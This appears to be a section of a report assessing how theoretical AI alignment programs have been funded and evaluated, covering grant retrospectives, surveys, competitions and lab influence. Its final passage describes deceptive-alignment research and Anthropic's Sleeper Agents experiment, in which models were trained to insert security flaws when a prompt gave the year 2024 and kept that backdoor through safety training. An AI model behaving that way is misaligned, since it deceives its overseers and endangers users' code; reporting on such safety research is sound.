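Famous researchers are a biased sample of the people trust-based funders have supported. Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, reduced this problem in 2021 by looking at 28 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For the rest, he searched briefly for what each grantee had produced and compared it with what the fund could have expected.

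| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants with enough information to judge, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. Including the six unclear grants would lower the share to 48% if they all fell short, or raise it to 74% if they all succeeded. Those six were larger than average and account for 36% of the money.

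These figures are evidence against the idea that most trust-based grants produce nothing. They do not show that the grants were a good use of money, because an ambitious project that falls short of expectations can still achieve more than a modest one that exceeds them. Sempere was also the only judge, and a quick search favours people who publish online. The fund supported many things besides alignment research in those years, so the figures do not describe alignment grants alone. Sempere had no rejected applicants to compare with the grantees, so his scores cannot show whether a panel that looked only at the projects would have chosen better.

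### Surveys and votes

Arb Research's yearly surveys of technical AI safety cover a much wider range of work. For each research agenda, they list the people involved, estimated staff, funders, the year's output and published criticisms. The surveys are useful for finding objections, but they do not rank the agendas. The handful of names under Wentworth's and Kosoy's programs shows that few people have taken up this work, but not whether others examined it and found it unconvincing or never looked at it.

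Few people have been able to examine Kosoy's work closely. David Matolcsi spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism in a mentoring program and published what he called a "mostly critical" review in 2023. He reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the original series of posts. One of his objections was that, in a later part of the theory, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. If minds are computations, such an agent could not consider a life of pure suffering worse than no life. Kosoy accepts that this is a problem.

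Wentworth's program is also hard to evaluate independently. A former head of MIRI's communications team, who began working full-time with him on natural abstractions in 2026, found that a few hours of Wentworth's explanations supplied about a week's worth of material to study. Much of it was background that Wentworth had never properly written down. An outside reviewer would miss that background, and a colleague who hears it is hardly independent.

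LessWrong, where much of this research first appeared, holds an annual vote on which posts have lasted best. Voting takes place at least a year after publication, so the results reflect more than initial enthusiasm. The opening post of the series *Embedded Agency* came first in the vote on posts from 2018, and Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* was in the top ten for 2022.

The voters, however, are the site's own users. They include many of the people who wrote references for the four programs, and they need no particular expertise in a post's subject. The first vote was limited to users with at least 1,000 points from other users' upvotes, while later votes were open to anyone whose account was old enough. The results are decent evidence that *Embedded Agency* changed how this community talks about agents, which is what supporters of "deconfusion" hoped for. They provide little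 evidence about whether the ideas will help align an AI system.

### Recent competitions for alignment funding

Funders have recently held much larger open competitions than the one MIRI won in 2015. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff chose 101 for full proposals, and expert reviewers and a moderation board helped select the final 60, at most 7.5% of applications, compared with about 12% in 2015. The coalition behind the project, which includes governments, charities and several AI companies, contributed £27 million.

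UK AISI welcomed theoretical proposals to the competition. When announcing it, the institute said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders its questions roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and invites proposals on problems that are not listed. The winners include projects in mathematics, learning theory and economics.

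UK AISI picked out three projects to show the range. In one, a team led by economists at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In another, two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. In the third, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero aims to build an AI that judges how reliable information is and has as few goals of its own as possible. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, is also backing a project that uses game theory to seek provable guarantees about groups of AI agents.

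None of these projects comes from the four programs, but several share their aims. Agent foundations also studies cooperation between agents, and Kosoy also wants guarantees that rest on proofs. So at least some reviewers will fund theory about future AI systems. The academics among these winners mostly use methods that people in an established discipline already know how to check, whereas MIRI and Wentworth often had to propose the definitions first. Four examples are too few to show that this explains the funding decisions.

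The selection process may also have helped unusual proposals. Staff judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the strength of the team. A request for a year's salary to find the right definition of an agent would probably lose points for feasibility and actionability. But staff then worked with shortlisted applicants to explain more clearly how their research would help. Ordinary reviewers rarely do this, and it addresses one of the most common complaints about MIRI's papers in 2016, that readers could not see their purpose.

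In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million across 21 areas. Most involved experiments on language models, but a few were open to theory, and one was for "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Applicants began with a summary of at most 300 words, which is much easier to write for a familiar idea than for an agenda as hard to explain as Kosoy's.

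These competitions are not a dependable source of support either. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered grants of up to £1 million, but the institute does not expect to run a similar program in 2026. Several members of the alignment team that ran the competition left to start Resolution. They had helped choose 60 projects by formal review, and Resolution then hired the agent foundations researchers directly.

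### What frontier laboratories use

No leading AI company is known to train its models with logical induction, infra-Bayesianism or natural latents. Resolution claims more broadly that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. Its founders were raising money for a bigger organisation, so they had a reason to stress what small ones had failed to do. But they also believe in theory and had worked in the field for years, so they would have had good reason to mention a success.

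Laboratories have used some by-products of the programs. The clearest case is Anthropic's use of steering in its safety tests.

The field has taken up more of this research's ideas than its theorems. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger wrote with Garrabrant and others in 2019, described an AI system that behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Gillen counts the paper as part of the tradition the new team wants to continue. Hubinger moved to Anthropic, where he led a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*. His team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

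The experiment used ordinary machine learning and no mathematics from agent foundations. Its question came from the older work, as did a researcher who thought it was worth asking. Other people had worried about deceptive AI before 2019, so laboratories might well have run similar tests without MIRI. Still, this influence on a frontier laboratory is more direct than that of any of the programs' theorems.
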